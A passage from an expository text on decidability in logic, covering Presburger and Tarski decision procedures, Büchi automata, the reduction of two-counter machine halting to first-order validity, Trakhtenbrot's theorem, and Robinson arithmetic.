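The axioms justify each step, so the theory proves every sentence that the procedure reduces to "true" and refutes all the others. The theory is therefore complete, so the fractions and the real numbers satisfy exactly the same sentences about order. The real numbers include the square root of 2, which is not a fraction, but no first-order sentence that uses only < and = can express this difference.

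### Arithmetic with addition

Mojżesz Presburger, a student of Tarski's, used quantifier elimination to decide arithmetic with addition but not multiplication. Murawski lists the axioms of *Presburger arithmetic* as those of Peano arithmetic for zero, successor and addition, with induction for formulas in this smaller language. Presburger's result (1928–1930) shows that the theory is complete as well as decidable.

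The procedure is easier to follow for the integers, in a language with addition, order and a name for each integer. It also works for the natural numbers, because we can translate a sentence about them into one about the integers by restricting every quantifier to numbers that are at least 0. Murawski calls this kind of translation the method of interpretation. The language has no multiplication sign, but we can write 2x for x + x.

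Quantifier elimination does not work in this language as it stands. The formula ∃x (y = 2x) means that y is even. A quantifier-free formula about y can only combine comparisons such as 3y < 100. Each comparison has the same truth value for all sufficiently large y, so the whole formula does too. But large numbers alternate between even and odd, so no such formula means "y is even". The remedy is to add a divisibility predicate for each number from 2 upwards, such as 2 | y for "2 divides y". These predicates don't let us express anything new, since 2 | y is equivalent to ∃x (y = 2x), but they let us express divisibility without a quantifier.

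In 1972 D. C. Cooper published an efficient elimination step that avoids rewriting the formula as separate conjunctions. Suppose we want to remove ∃x from ∃x φ(x), where φ has no quantifiers. For integers, s = t is equivalent to s < t + 1 ∧ t < s + 1, and ¬(s < t) is equivalent to t < s + 1. We can therefore write φ using only "and", "or", comparisons, divisibility conditions and negated divisibility conditions. If x has coefficients other than 1, we multiply the comparisons and divisibility conditions so that x has the same coefficient k everywhere. We then write x for kx and add the condition k | x.

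Now x occurs only in lower bounds a < x, upper bounds x < b, and conditions on whether some number d divides x + t or t − x. Let L be the set of all the lower bounds a, and let D be the least common multiple of all the numbers d, or 1 if there are none. Let φ*(x) be the formula that results from φ(x) when we write "false" for each lower bound and "true" for each upper bound. This is what φ amounts to when x is a sufficiently large negative number. Cooper's step, in which ⋁ means "or" over all the listed cases, is:

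∃x φ(x) ⇔ ⋁(j = 1, …, D) φ*(j) ∨ ⋁(j = 1, …, D) ⋁(a in L) φ(a + j)

To see why this works, suppose some x satisfies φ, and keep subtracting D from it. This does not affect the divisibility conditions, and the upper bounds remain true. If φ remains true after every subtraction, it is true for arbitrarily large negative numbers, where it agrees with φ*. Since φ*(x) depends only on the remainder when x is divided by D, φ* is then true for some number from 1 to D. If φ eventually becomes false, the subtraction that made it false must have violated some lower bound a < x. The last number that satisfied φ was then greater than a but no greater than a + D, so it is a + j for some j from 1 to D. Conversely, if φ*(j) is true, we can find an x that satisfies φ by subtracting a large enough multiple of D from j.

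We can test the step on the sentence "every y is 2x or 2x + 1", that is, ∀y ∃x (y = 2x ∨ y = 2x + 1). Turning the equations into comparisons, writing x for 2x and adding 2 | x gives:

∃x (2 | x ∧ ((y − 1 < x ∧ x < y + 1) ∨ (y − 2 < x ∧ x < y)))

Here D is 2 and the lower bounds are y − 1 and y − 2. Both alternatives contain a lower bound, so φ* is false. That leaves three values of x to try:

- y satisfies the first pair of bounds, which leaves the condition 2 | y.
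- y + 1 violates both upper bounds, so it gives "false".
- y − 1 satisfies the second pair of bounds, which leaves 2 | (y − 1).

The inner part of the sentence therefore becomes 2 | y ∨ 2 | (y − 1). To handle ∀y, we look for a counterexample, a y for which neither condition holds. There are no bounds on y and D is again 2, so it is enough to try 1 and 2. Since 2 divides 1 − 1 and 2 divides 2, neither is a counterexample. The sentence is therefore true.

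For "every y is 2x", the same step reduces the inner part to 2 | y. We again try 1 and 2, and since 2 does not divide 1, the sentence is false.

In 1954 the American logician Martin Davis wrote a program for Presburger's original procedure and ran it on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which had about five kilobytes of memory. It was probably the first computer program to prove a mathematical theorem. Davis later wrote that its great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. With divisibility predicates, this theorem is (2 | x ∧ 2 | y) → 2 | (x + y), and a person can verify it by checking four combinations of even and odd. The program could not go much further, because the amount of computation the procedure requires grows extremely fast with the length of the sentence.

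A procedure that decides sentences about integers can also help show that some formulas of pure logic are not theorems. Let S be the sentence that nothing bears R to itself, R is transitive, and everything bears R to something. Only infinite structures satisfy S, so a search for finite countermodels to ¬S will not find one. Elad and Shoham (2026), in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, represent infinite structures by formulas of integer arithmetic. For S, the domain can be the integers greater than 0, and R(x,y) can mean x < y. Substituting these definitions turns S into a sentence about integers, which Cooper's procedure finds to be true. A program that tries all such representations in turn will eventually find this countermodel to ¬S. It still runs forever on some non-theorems, because not all of them have a countermodel of this kind.

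Murawski also lists Skolem's 1930 decision procedure for the theory of the natural numbers with multiplication but not addition. No procedure decides the theory with both operations.

### The real numbers with addition and multiplication

For the real numbers, a decision procedure exists even with both addition and multiplication. Tarski found one around 1930 and published it in full after the Second World War. As with the integers, quantifier elimination requires adding a predicate to the language, in this case order. The formula ∃x (x² = y) is true exactly when y ≥ 0. A quantifier-free formula about y built only from polynomial equations is true either of finitely many numbers or of all but finitely many, so it cannot be equivalent to y ≥ 0.

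The best-known example of quantifier elimination for the real numbers is the test for whether a quadratic equation has a solution:

∃x (ax² + bx + c = 0) ⇔ (a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ b ≠ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ b = 0 ∧ c = 0)

If a is not 0, multiplying ax² + bx + c = 0 by 4a and rearranging gives (2ax + b)² = b² − 4ac. This has a solution exactly when the right-hand side, the *discriminant*, is not negative. If a is 0, the equation is bx + c = 0, which has a solution unless b is 0 and c is not. The sentence ∀b ∃x (x² + bx + 1 = 0) therefore becomes ∀b (b² − 4 ≥ 0), which is false because the inequality fails when b is 0.

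No general formula solves equations of degree five or higher using only arithmetic operations and taking roots, but Tarski just needed to determine whether a solution exists. To do this, he extended a method for counting real roots that Charles Sturm had announced in 1829. Sturm's method starts with a polynomial and its derivative. It divides the first by the second, takes the remainder with its sign reversed, and repeats this with the last two polynomials until the remainder is zero. We then count how often the sign changes along this sequence of polynomials, first for very large negative x and then for very large positive x. The first count minus the second is the number of different real roots.

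For ax² + bx + c with a > 0, the sequence is:

ax² + bx + c,  2ax + b,  (b² − 4ac)/4a

For very large negative x, the first two signs are plus and minus. For very large positive x, both are plus. The third sign is always that of the discriminant. If the discriminant is positive, the signs change twice in the first case and never in the second, so the polynomial has two roots. If it is negative, the signs change once in each case, so there are no roots. If it is zero, the sequence stops after two terms, and the signs change once in the first case and never in the second, so there is one root.

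This calculation uses only the signs of expressions in a, b and c. Tarski extended it to any combination of polynomial equations and inequalities in x, replacing ∃x with a finite list of cases about the signs of polynomials in the other variables. Once no variables remain, the program only has to compare particular numbers.

The procedure also gives a complete set of axioms, the axioms for *real closed fields*. These are ordered fields in which every positive number has a square root and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. A sentence in this language is true of the real numbers exactly when it follows from these axioms. The procedure also decides elementary geometry, because coordinates turn statements about points, lines and circles into statements about real numbers.

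Tarski's procedure was far too slow for practical use. In 1975 George Collins published a much faster one, *cylindrical algebraic decomposition*. It divides the space of all possible values of the variables into finitely many regions called cells. Every polynomial in the sentence has the same sign (positive, zero or negative) throughout a cell, so a program only has to test one sample point per cell. The method is called "cylindrical" because the cells are stacked in columns above the cells of a space with one variable fewer.

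For ∀b ∃x (x² + bx + 1 = 0), the program first calculates the discriminant b² − 4. Its roots, −2 and 2, are the values of b at which the number of solutions for x changes. They divide the line of possible values of b into five cells: the two roots themselves and the three intervals around them. The program can use −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3 as sample points. At b = 0 the polynomial is x² + 1, which is always positive. The equation therefore has no real solution for any b in this cell, so the sentence is false. Collins's method made it practical to decide many small problems by computer, and computer algebra systems still use it.

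### Turning formulas into automata

The decision procedures of J. Richard Büchi and Michael Rabin turn formulas into simple machines to decide theories that quantify over sets as well as individual objects. According to Murawski, Büchi (1960) and Calvin Elgot (1961) first decided a theory of the natural numbers with successor and quantifiers over finite sets. In 1962 Büchi extended this result to all sets of natural numbers.

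A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and changes its state according to a fixed table. We can represent a set of natural numbers by an infinite string of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in place n if n belongs to the set. Counting places from 0, the even numbers are 101010…. To represent several sets, we stack their strings in rows, and the automaton reads one column at a time. A single number is represented as a set with one member. Büchi's automata have some states marked as accepting. The table may allow more than one next state, and the automaton accepts an infinite string if some way of reading it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

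For each formula, the procedure builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings whose sets satisfy it. The simplest formulas, such as "n belongs to X", need only small automata. For "and", the procedure combines two automata into one that runs both at once. For "not", it needs an automaton that accepts exactly the strings the original rejects, and constructing one for infinite strings was the hardest part of Büchi's proof. For "there exists a set X", it deletes the row for X and lets the automaton try either symbol in its place. Once the procedure has dealt with every quantifier in a sentence, no rows remain, and the sentence is true exactly when the automaton still has an accepting run. A program can test this by looking for an accepting state that the automaton can reach from the start and then return to. The automaton has finitely many states, so this search always ends.

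An automaton with two states can check the claim that some set contains exactly the even numbers by alternately requiring a 1 and a 0. It can return to its starting state after two symbols, so the test finds an endless accepting run and the claim is true. If we also require the set to contain 3, the automaton needs a 1 where the pattern requires a 0. No accepting run remains, so the new claim is false.

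Automata can also decide Presburger arithmetic if we write natural numbers in binary. To check x + y = z, an automaton reads the three numbers in parallel, starting from the last digit, and stores only whether there is a 1 to carry. For 3 + 1 = 4, the digits in the first column it reads are 1, 1 and 0, so it carries a 1. In the second they are 1, 0 and 0, so it carries another 1. In the third they are 0, 0 and 1, which uses up the carried 1, and the automaton accepts.

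In 1969 Rabin extended Büchi's result from a line to an infinite tree in which every point has two successors. Rabin's automata start at the root and continue along both branches at each point. The procedure again ends by testing whether the automaton accepts anything, but building an automaton for the negation of a formula is considerably harder for trees than for a line.

### The real numbers with exponentiation

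Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable if we add the exponential function eˣ to the language. This question, *Tarski's exponential function problem*, is still open. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) explains that one obstacle is the failure of quantifier elimination in this language, shown by a counterexample of Osgood. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is nevertheless equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there exists" quantifiers at the front.

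In the same year, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory is decidable if the real version of *Schanuel's conjecture* is true. They showed that the theory is decidable if an algorithm can determine whether any given equation of the form p(x₁, …, xₙ, eˣ¹, …, eˣⁿ) = 0 has a real solution, where p is a polynomial with rational coefficients. The conjecture implies that such an algorithm exists.

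The real version of Schanuel's conjecture concerns any n nonzero real numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials there are n that together satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, apart from trivial ones such as 0 = 0. For example, the exponentials of 1 and e are e and eᵉ, so the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and eᵉ.

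Relations of this kind matter because a program can calculate eᵉ to as many digits as we like but cannot confirm by calculating digits that an expression is exactly zero. If the expression is not zero, the calculation eventually shows this, but otherwise the program only finds more zeros. Schanuel's conjecture would restrict the possible coincidences enough for another search to confirm when the expression is zero.

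Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of Macintyre and Wilkie's result, using a simple set of axioms. Besides the axioms of ordered fields, these state that e⁰ = 1, that eˣ is its own derivative, and that every non-empty set that a formula defines has a least upper bound if it has any upper bound. If the real version of Schanuel's conjecture is true, these axioms form a complete theory, so a program can decide it by searching for proofs. The axioms are true of the real numbers whether or not the conjecture is true, so the program never gives a wrong answer. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program always halts. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, survey many other algorithms that depend on the conjecture to halt or to give correct answers.

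Results from 2026 do not seem to have removed this condition. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes the decidability of the theory as a conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October, includes nine groups of results on logic and computability but none on Tarski's problem, though absence from a selection is weak evidence. Better evidence is that in November D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture to prove the main theorem of *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

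A counterexample to Schanuel's conjecture would not necessarily mean that the theory is undecidable. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory is decidable if and only if a weaker form of the conjecture is true, and the weaker form might be true even if the full conjecture is false.

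## Why no procedure decides first-order logic

The procedures of Löwenheim, Presburger, Tarski and Büchi each rely on a limit to what their language can express. Sentences whose only predicate is equality, for example, can describe only the size of a domain. First-order logic with two-place predicates has no such limit. Its sentences can describe the run of any computer program, so a procedure that decides which sentences are valid would also decide which programs eventually halt. No program can do that, so no procedure can decide validity in first-order logic, as Church and Turing proved.

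### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to find a program that takes any program P and any input and determines whether P halts on that input or runs forever. Running P and waiting is not enough, because if P has not halted yet, it may still halt later.

Suppose that a program H solves the halting problem. University of Exeter's *Turing Machines and the Decision Problem for First-order Logic*, a set of lecture notes, derives a contradiction by changing H slightly. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so one program can take another's text as its input, as compilers do. Let I be the program that takes the text of any program P and follows two steps:

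1. Use H to determine whether P halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, repeat an empty loop forever. If the answer is no, halt.

For every program P, the program I halts on the text of P exactly when P does not halt on its own text. If P is I itself, then I halts on its own text exactly when it does not, which is impossible. Anyone who had H could easily write I, so H does not exist.

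Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. It uses a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text, in the same order. Each cell records whether the program in that row halts on the text in that column. The program I does the opposite of what the diagonal cells record, so its row would differ from the first row in the first column, the second row in the second column, and so on. I therefore has no row in the table, although the table is supposed to contain every program.

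The argument does not depend on how H works, so it also rules out methods that nobody has thought of yet. But it does not rule out programs that are never wrong but sometimes give no answer. If H is such a program, it gives no answer when asked whether I halts on its own text, since either answer would be wrong. I then waits forever for H, so we know that I does not halt, even though H never gives that answer.

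The problem is no easier for programs without input. Given any program and an input, we can write a program without input that first stores the given input in memory and then runs the original program on it. A procedure for programs without input would therefore solve the general problem too.

### Machines with two counters

The translation into logic is shortest for a very simple kind of computer, the *two-counter machine*, which the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky introduced. It has two counters, each holding a natural number of any size, and a numbered list of instructions, the last of which is to halt. Each of the others has one of two forms:

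- Add 1 to a certain counter and go on to the next instruction.
- If a certain counter is 0, jump to instruction j. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go on to the next instruction.

Such a machine can compute everything that a Turing machine can. *First-Order Logic* (Ben-Ari, 2012) explains that one extremely large number can encode everything on a Turing machine's tape. The symbols to the left and right of the machine's current position are the digits of two numbers, and the machine's moves are simple arithmetic on them, which a machine with several counters can do. Two counters can replace several by storing, for example, the numbers a, b and c as the single number 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. If a, b and c are 3, 1 and 2, this number is 600. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles 600 by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first counter and adding 2 to the second. To test whether a is 0, it checks whether the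 number is odd.

This is an impractical way to calculate, but the two-counter machine halts exactly when the original program does. So no program can decide whether a two-counter machine halts when started with both counters at 0. *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction* adds that the set of machines that run forever is not even semi-decidable. This follows from Post's theorem, because we can list the machines that halt by running them all in parallel.

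### Translating a machine into a sentence

CMI's *Undecidability of First Order Logic* (2015), lecture notes from the Chennai Mathematical Institute, gives the translation in full. The language has a constant 0, a function symbol S for successor, and a two-place predicate for each instruction. The intended meaning of Cᵢ(x,y) is that the machine at some point reaches instruction i with x in the first counter and y in the second. Each instruction except the last becomes a sentence:

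| Instruction i | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first counter | ∀x ∀y (Cᵢ(x,y) → Cᵢ₊₁(Sx,y)) |
| Add 1 to the second counter | ∀x ∀y (Cᵢ(x,y) → Cᵢ₊₁(x,Sy)) |
| If the first counter is 0, go to j; otherwise subtract 1 | ∀y (Cᵢ(0,y) → Cⱼ(0,y)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (Cᵢ(Sx,y) → Cᵢ₊₁(x,y)) |
| If the second counter is 0, go to j; otherwise subtract 1 | ∀x (Cᵢ(x,0) → Cⱼ(x,0)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (Cᵢ(x,Sy) → Cᵢ₊₁(x,y)) |

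The language needs no symbol for subtraction, because every number except 0 has the form Sx, and subtracting 1 from it leaves x. If the instruction to halt is number n, the formula for the whole machine is:

(C₀(0,0) ∧ all the instruction sentences) → ∃x ∃y Cₙ(x,y)

It means that if the machine starts at instruction 0 with both counters at 0 and follows its instructions, it reaches the halt instruction.

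Here is a machine that halts after two steps:

- Instruction 0: add 1 to the first counter.
- Instruction 1: if the first counter is 0, go to instruction 0; otherwise subtract 1 from it.
- Instruction 2: halt.

Its formula is:

(C₀(0,0) ∧ ∀x ∀y (C₀(x,y) → C₁(Sx,y)) ∧ ∀y (C₁(0,y) → C₀(0,y)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (C₁(Sx,y) → C₂(x,y))) → ∃x ∃y C₂(x,y)

We can prove this formula by following the machine's steps. We assume everything before the main arrow. From C₀(0,0) and the sentence after it, we get C₁(S0,0), which describes the machine after one step. The last sentence before the main arrow then gives C₂(0,0), which describes the machine after two steps. So some x and y satisfy C₂(x,y).

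Now let instruction 1 test the second counter instead of the first. The second counter is always 0, so the machine returns to instruction 0 every time, and the first counter grows forever. The new formula is:

(C₀(0,0) ∧ ∀x ∀y (C₀(x,y) → C₁(Sx,y)) ∧ ∀x (C₁(x,0) → C₀(x,0)) ∧ ∀x ∀y (C₁(x,Sy) → C₂(x,y))) → ∃x ∃y C₂(x,y)

This formula is false in the natural numbers if the predicates record what the machine does. C₀(x,y) is then true when y is 0, C₁(x,y) is true when y is 0 and x is at least 1, and C₂(x,y) is never true. Everything before the main arrow is true. In particular, ∀x ∀y (C₁(x,Sy) → C₂(x,y)) is true because Sy is never 0, so C₁(x,Sy) is always false. But what follows the main arrow is false, so the formula has a countermodel and is not valid.

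### Both directions of the proof

The same reasoning works for every two-counter machine. Suppose first that the machine halts, and assume everything before the arrow in its formula. We can then prove a statement about each stage of the run: if the machine is at instruction i with a and b in its counters, we can prove Cᵢ(a,b), where we write the number a as 0 preceded by a copies of S. For the start, C₀(0,0) is one of the assumptions. For each later stage, we use the sentence for the instruction that the machine has just followed:

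- If the instruction adds 1 to the first counter, its sentence leads from Cᵢ(a,b) to Cᵢ₊₁(Sa,b).
- If it tests the first counter and a is 0, the first half of its sentence leads to Cⱼ(0,b).
- If it tests the first counter and a is not 0, then a is the successor of a − 1, and the second half leads to Cᵢ₊₁(a − 1,b).

The second counter works in the same way. When the machine halts, we have proved Cₙ(a,b) for some a and b, and ∃x ∃y Cₙ(x,y) follows. The machine's formula is therefore provable, and hence valid.

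Suppose instead that the machine runs forever. Over the natural numbers, let Cᵢ(x,y) be true exactly when the machine reaches instruction i with counter values x and y. Then C₀(0,0) is true, and so is every instruction sentence, because a machine that reaches one stage also reaches the next. But the machine never reaches instruction n, so ∃x ∃y Cₙ(x,y) is false. The formula therefore has a countermodel, so it is neither valid nor provable.

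This is a *reduction* of the halting problem to the decision problem for first-order logic, meaning a computable translation from the inputs of one problem to the inputs of the other that preserves the answers. If a program could decide which formulas are valid, we could determine whether any given two-counter machine halts by running the program on its formula. No program can do this for every machine, so none decides validity. The same argument shows that none decides provability. It needs only the easy fact that provable formulas are valid, not Gödel's completeness theorem.

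Some structures satisfy the conditions before the arrow in unintended ways. In a domain with just one object, S0 and 0 are the same, so the looping machine's last instruction sentence leads from C₁(0,0) to C₂(0,0), although the machine never halts. The formula is still not valid, because a single countermodel is enough to refute it. *First-Order Logic*, a set of slides from the Technical University of Munich, uses machines that jump when two registers hold equal numbers. Proving what such a machine does next may require proving that two numbers are different, so the slides add axioms that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors.

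A machine can run forever even though its description does not imply that it never halts. Our looping machine is an example, because neither "it halts" nor "it does not halt" follows from its description. If every predicate is true of every pair of numbers, the conditions before the arrow hold and C₂ is true of something, so "it does not halt" does not follow. If the predicates record only what the machine does, C₂ is true of nothing, so "it halts" does not follow. The University of Exeter's notes wrongly state that exactly one of the two follows from the description of any machine. If that were true, we could solve the halting problem by searching for a proof of each.

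The search for finite countermodels sometimes succeeds on these formulas. The looping machine's formula has a countermodel with two objects, 0 and 1, in which 1 is the successor of both. C₀ is true of (0,0) and (1,0), C₁ is true only of (1,0), and C₂ is true of nothing. But some machine that runs forever must have a formula with only infinite countermodels. Otherwise, we could decide whether any machine halts by alternating between a search for proofs and a search for finite countermodels.

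The University of Siegen's *Logic II* also concludes that the satisfiable formulas are not semi-decidable. We can list the valid formulas by searching for proofs, so if we could also list those that are not valid, Post's theorem would give a decision procedure, which is impossible. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not valid, so no program can list the satisfiable formulas either. This confirms von Neumann's suspicion from the 1920s that no mechanical method can confirm unprovability in every case where it holds.

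The proof needs only a small vocabulary. In *The First-order Calculus is Undecidable*, Floyd (1987) points out that first-order logic is already undecidable with only two-place predicates, one constant and one function symbol. Logicians still use two-counter machines to show that other problems are undecidable. *The Universal Fragment of Presburger Arithmetic with Unary Uninterpreted Predicates is Undecidable* (2017) uses them for Presburger arithmetic with added one-place predicates that have no fixed meaning. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) translates each machine into a sentence that is true in a particular structure exactly when the machine halts, which reduces halting to truth in that structure rather than to validity.

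### Can a program learn to recognise endless searches?

A diagonal argument shows that every method fails, but not what goes wrong with a particular one. In *Explaining the undecidability of first-order logic*, Lampert and Nakano (2024) examine the natural idea of stopping a proof search once it starts repeating itself.

This works in simple cases. If a line of search derives exactly the same formula twice, there is no point in continuing it, and for some classes of formulas this rule is enough for a decision procedure. It is not enough for the looping machine, where the derivation continues as follows:

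C₀(0,0), C₁(S0,0), C₀(S0,0), C₁(SS0,0), C₀(SS0,0), …

No formula ever occurs twice, but the pattern is obvious. A program that answered "not provable" whenever it recognised such a pattern would be right about this machine but wrong about one that stores a million in its second counter, then repeatedly subtracts 1 from it and adds 1 to the first counter, halting when the second is empty. That machine's derivation also follows a simple pattern for a very long time before it ends.

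The test can't be refined to recognise only patterns that never end. Lampert and Nakano show why by constructing pairs of formulas in which one is refutable and the other is satisfiable, but only in an infinite domain. The search for a refutation of the first is finite, and all of it except the last step also occurs within the endless search for the second. A program that uses only the pattern of steps so far therefore can't determine whether the search is about to succeed.

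### The proofs of 1936

Two-counter machines came after Church's and Turing's proofs. In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), Church started from the lambda calculus. Some of its expressions eventually reach a form that allows no further substitution, while others can go on changing forever. Church proved that no recursive function determines which expressions reach such a form, and this problem plays the same role as the halting problem.

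*A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (Church, 1936) extended the result to first-order logic. Church added symbols to first-order logic for the number 1, equality, successor and a function that lists all the expressions a given expression can turn into. The axioms for this function are the equations that define it step by step. Church showed that the resulting system is undecidable, replaced its function symbols with predicates, and joined all the added axioms into a single formula U. A formula of the system is then provable exactly when a corresponding formula U → R is provable in pure logic. The same method reduces provability in any theory with finitely many axioms to provability in pure logic, and the part of our formula before the arrow corresponds to U.

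Church also needed to know that the added axioms do not prove that some number has a simple property while refuting this for each individual number. He relied on a consistency proof by Paul Bernays, a colleague of Hilbert's. The two-counter proof instead uses the natural numbers directly as a countermodel.

Turing's proof is much closer to the modern one. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number, so Turing asked whether a machine ever prints the symbol 0. An earlier part of the paper shows that no machine can determine this for every machine. Turing then constructed a formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. The formula has predicates for the symbol on each square of the tape at each stage, the square the machine is reading, and the machine's state. It is long partly because it must express that every square except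 the one being read keeps its symbol. It has the same structure as the modern formula, with the starting position and the instructions together implying that a 0 appears somewhere.

In an appendix added to his paper in August 1936, Turing sketched a proof that the lambda calculus and his machines can compute the same sequences. In his later *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church acknowledged that Turing had worked independently. He also wrote that Turing's definition has the advantage of making its agreement with the ordinary notion of an effective method "evident immediately".

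According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's 1931 paper already contained enough to prove that first-order logic is undecidable, but nobody noticed until Martin Davis pointed it out in 1965. One way to see this is through a lesser-known theorem in the same paper about statements that every number has a certain property, where a simple calculation can check the property for any given number. Gödel showed how to translate any such statement into a formula of first-order logic that is satisfiable exactly when the statement is true. "After x steps the machine has not halted" is such a property, so a decision procedure for satisfiability would solve the halting problem.

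Church's and Turing's work still added to Gödel's, because there was no exact definition of a mechanical method in 1931. Stephen Kleene, who worked closely with Church, wrote that Turing "had his own train of thought, quite unalloyed by any input from Gödel".

### Where the Church–Turing thesis comes in

The halting argument applies to Turing machines and programs in ordinary programming languages, and two-counter machines can provably simulate both. We can therefore prove, without the Church–Turing thesis, that any computer program proposed as a decision procedure must sometimes fail. We need the thesis only to extend this result to every mechanical method. Someone who rejects it could still hope for a method that a person can follow by rote but no computer can carry out, though nobody has found one.

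A computer-checked proof makes this division particularly clear. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) proved in Lean 4 that no algorithm decides which sentences are provable in first-order logic with the symbols of arithmetic. The theorem uses the exact definition of a computable set in Lean's mathematical library, so it does not depend on the thesis. They first proved that a theory of arithmetic with finitely many axioms is undecidable and then joined the axioms into one sentence, rather than translating machines into formulas.

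### Validity in finite structures

Considering only finite structures would avoid infinite countermodels and be enough for many purposes in computer science, but it makes proving things harder. The Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that the set of sentences true in every finite structure is not even semi-decidable.

Two-counter machines again give a short proof. The formula needs to change, because a finite structure has to contain the whole run of a machine that halts and must have no room for an endless one. We use three-place predicates, where Dᵢ(t,x,y) means that after t steps the machine is at instruction i with x and y in its counters. Instead of S, the language has an order sign <. We write N(x,x′) as an abbreviation for "x′ comes immediately after x". For each machine, let G be the sentence that joins the following conditions with "and":

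- < arranges all the objects in a single line, and 0 is the first.
- The machine starts correctly: D₀(0,0,0).
- Each instruction except the last leads to a further step. For example, if instruction i adds 1 to the first counter, the condition is ∀t ∀x ∀y (Dᵢ(t,x,y) → ∃t′ ∃x′ (N(t,t′) ∧ N(x,x′) ∧ Dᵢ₊₁(t′,x′,y))).

If the machine halts after m steps, G is true in a structure whose objects are the numbers from 0 to m. These numbers are enough to describe the run because each step adds at most 1 to a counter. For the machine that halts after two steps, the domain is 0, 1 and 2, and the run is D₀(0,0,0), D₁(1,1,0), D₂(2,0,0). If the machine never halts, every step is followed by another, and each step needs a new object to represent its time, so G is false in every finite structure.

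The negation ¬G is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. If a program could list the sentences true in every finite structure, we could use it to list the machines that run forever, and no program can do that.

No procedure decides validity over all structures or validity over finite structures. A finite search can confirm validity over all structures, but over finite structures it can confirm only that a sentence is not valid. In the first case, a machine that halts gives a valid formula, and its run provides a proof. In the second, a machine that halts gives a sentence ¬G that is not valid, and its run provides a countermodel.

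It follows that Gödel's completeness theorem has no counterpart for finite structures. If a formal system proved exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures, a search through its proofs would list these sentences. An ordinary proof system for first-order logic proves only some of them. For example, it does not prove ¬S, the sentence about transitive relations that has only infinite countermodels. Adding ¬S as an axiom would not solve the problem, and neither would adding any other set of axioms that a program can recognise.

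There is also no program that calculates, for every sentence, a size limit such that if the sentence is false in some finite structure, it is false in one within that limit. With such a program, we could decide whether a sentence is true in every finite structure by checking all the structures up to the limit.

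## Arithmetic, incompleteness and truth

Presburger's procedure decides arithmetic with addition alone, and Skolem's decides arithmetic with multiplication alone. With both operations, seven simple axioms are enough to generate an undecidable theory, and every consistent theory that includes it is also undecidable. The argument for this also leads to Gödel's incompleteness theorems and to a limit on defining truth.

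### What Robinson arithmetic can prove

The seven axioms are those of Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which Raphael Robinson introduced in 1950. With "for all" in front of each, they are:

1. ¬(Sx = 0)
2. Sx = Sy → x = y
3. ¬(x = 0) → ∃y (x = Sy)
4. x + 0 = x
5. x + Sy = S(x + y)
6. x × 0 = 0
7. x × Sy = (x × y) + x

Q lacks induction, so it cannot prove many simple generalisations, such as 0 + x = x. But it proves every true equation between particular numbers, because axioms 4 to 7 let us work out any sum or product. It also refutes every false one. To refute 2 + 2 = 3, for example, we use axioms 4 and 5 to turn 2 + 2 into SSSS0. If this were equal to SSS0, axiom 2 would let us remove three S's from each side, leaving S0 = 0, which contradicts axiom 1.

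Q can even rule out infinitely many candidates. The sentence ∃y (y + y = 3) means that 3 is even, where 3 is short for SSS0. To refute it, we apply axiom 3 three times, which shows that any y is 0, 1, 2 or of the form SSSz. For the first three values, y + y is 0, 2 and 4. If y is SSSz, axiom 5 turns y + y into SSS(y + z), and removing three S's from each side leaves y + z = 0. If z is 0, then y + z is y, which is a successor. If z is a successor, then so is y + z. Both cases contradict axiom 1.

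Yet Q does not prove that no number is both even and odd. The structure with the two extra objects a and b satisfies all of Q's axioms, and in it b + b = a, so a is even. Since a is its own successor, a = S(b + b) as well, so a is also odd.

### Representing decidable sets

A formula A(x) *represents* a set of natural numbers in a theory if the theory proves A(n) for every n in the set and proves ¬A(n) for every n outside it. In Q, for example, ∃y (y + y = x) represents the even numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that the sets representable in Q are exactly the decidable sets. The same is true of every consistent axiomatizable theory that contains Q.

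To see why every decidable set has such a formula, we have to describe the run of a program using only addition and multiplication. A run is a sequence of stages, but formulas of arithmetic refer only to single numbers. Gödel found a way to encode any finite sequence with two numbers, c and d. The terms of the sequence are the remainders when c is divided by d + 1, 2d + 1, 3d + 1 and so on. If c is 50 and d is 2, the divisors are 3, 5 and 7, and the sequence is 2, 0, 1.

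The formula z < y ∧ ∃w (x = (y × w) + z) expresses that z is the remainder of x divided by y, where z < y is short for ∃v (Sv + z = y). Using remainders to encode sequences, we can define the powers of 2 even though the language has no sign for exponentiation. A number y is a power of 2 if it occurs in a sequence that starts with 1 and doubles at each step. We can describe a two-counter machine in the same way, as a sequence in which each stage follows from the one before. Presburger arithmetic has no multiplication of variables, so this method is unavailable there.

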